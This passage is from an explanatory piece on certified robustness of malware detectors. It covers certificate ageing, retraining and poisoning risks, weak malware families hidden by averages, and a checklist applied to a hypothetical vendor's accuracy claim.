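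Most builders won't formally verify their code, but they can test it by attacking their own certified inputs. A successful attack inside the certified radius proves that something is wrong, but failed attacks don't show that the certificate is correct. For feature-convex and monotone networks, builders should also check the signs of the weights in the saved model.

### Ageing, retraining and weak families

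A certificate stays valid as long as the model and feature extractor don't change, but the share of malware with a certificate can shrink over time. In the Android study, MalSets had an F1 score of 76.9 in the six months that Herzog and colleagues used to choose its settings, and 38.4 over the next 30 months, despite monthly retraining. Part of the drop may come from choosing the settings that scored best in the earlier period.

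The false-alarm rate also worsens over time. Tong and colleagues' method assumes that future benign inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, and new software breaks that assumption. On the stream of a million files, false alarms from the 2013 monotone Windows detector would have risen from roughly 10,000 to 46,000 a day in about 15 months.

Retraining addresses ageing, but the old figures don't apply to the new model. It also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. If they plant harmful features in benign samples, a monotone detector might learn to give those features little weight, and malware that relies on them would score lower. Every certificate for the new model would still be valid, but fewer malicious files would have one. Builders can catch some of this by remeasuring $\alpha_2$ and $\Gamma$ before each release on a trusted test set kept out of the training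 data.

Averages can also hide types of malware that the detector handles badly. Suppose 95 per cent of the malicious test files belong to common families, of which the detector certifies 80 per cent, and the rest are ransomware, of which it certifies 10 per cent. The average is 76.5 per cent, but only the 10 per cent rate applies to a criminal using ransomware. New families barely affect an average. In one test set that Nguyen and colleagues used, only 363 of about 100,000 malicious files belonged to families missing from the training data. Missing every one of them would lower a detector's average by less than half a percentage point.

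### A checklist for published claims

A hypothetical company advertises a "provably robust" Windows scanner with 92 per cent certified accuracy. The scanner uses random deletion and voting, and its test set contains 2,000 malicious and 2,000 benign files.

| Question to ask | The company's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes does the certificate cover? | any 64 byte edits | leaves out the common attack of adding thousands of bytes |
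| Does the figure count malware that the scanner misses unaltered? | yes, as failures | sound |
| How many false alarms does the same threshold cause? | 3%, with both classes at 97% accuracy | 29,970 a day, and only 3% of alarms are real |
| Which files set the threshold? | the 2,000 benign test files | too few to promise 0.1%, and not separate from the test |
| How certain is each certificate? | 99.9% | about 2 of the 1,840 could be wrong, which is tolerable |
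| Who has checked the certifier? | only its authors | outsiders need the code, and should attack the certified files |
| How old are the test files? | from the same months as the training files | no evidence about newer malware |
| Which version of the model do the figures describe? | the one before the latest retraining | they don't apply to the product on sale |
| How do the results vary between families? | no answer | weak families may be hidden |

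The company repeats the test on its current model with 2,000 malicious files that appeared after training. It sets the threshold to allow one false alarm on a separate set of 5,000 equally recent benign files, which gives at least 95 per cent confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 0.1 per cent. The scanner now catches 74 per cent of the malware and certifies 61 per cent. If 1,000 of a million files a day were malicious, it would catch 740 of them and raise at most 999 false alarms.

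The new report also breaks the results down by family. One family accounts for 1,200 of the malicious files, and the scanner certifies 960 of them. It certifies only 260 of the other 800, or 32.5 per cent. A customer who expects attacks from many families should plan around that figure instead of the advertised 92 per cent.
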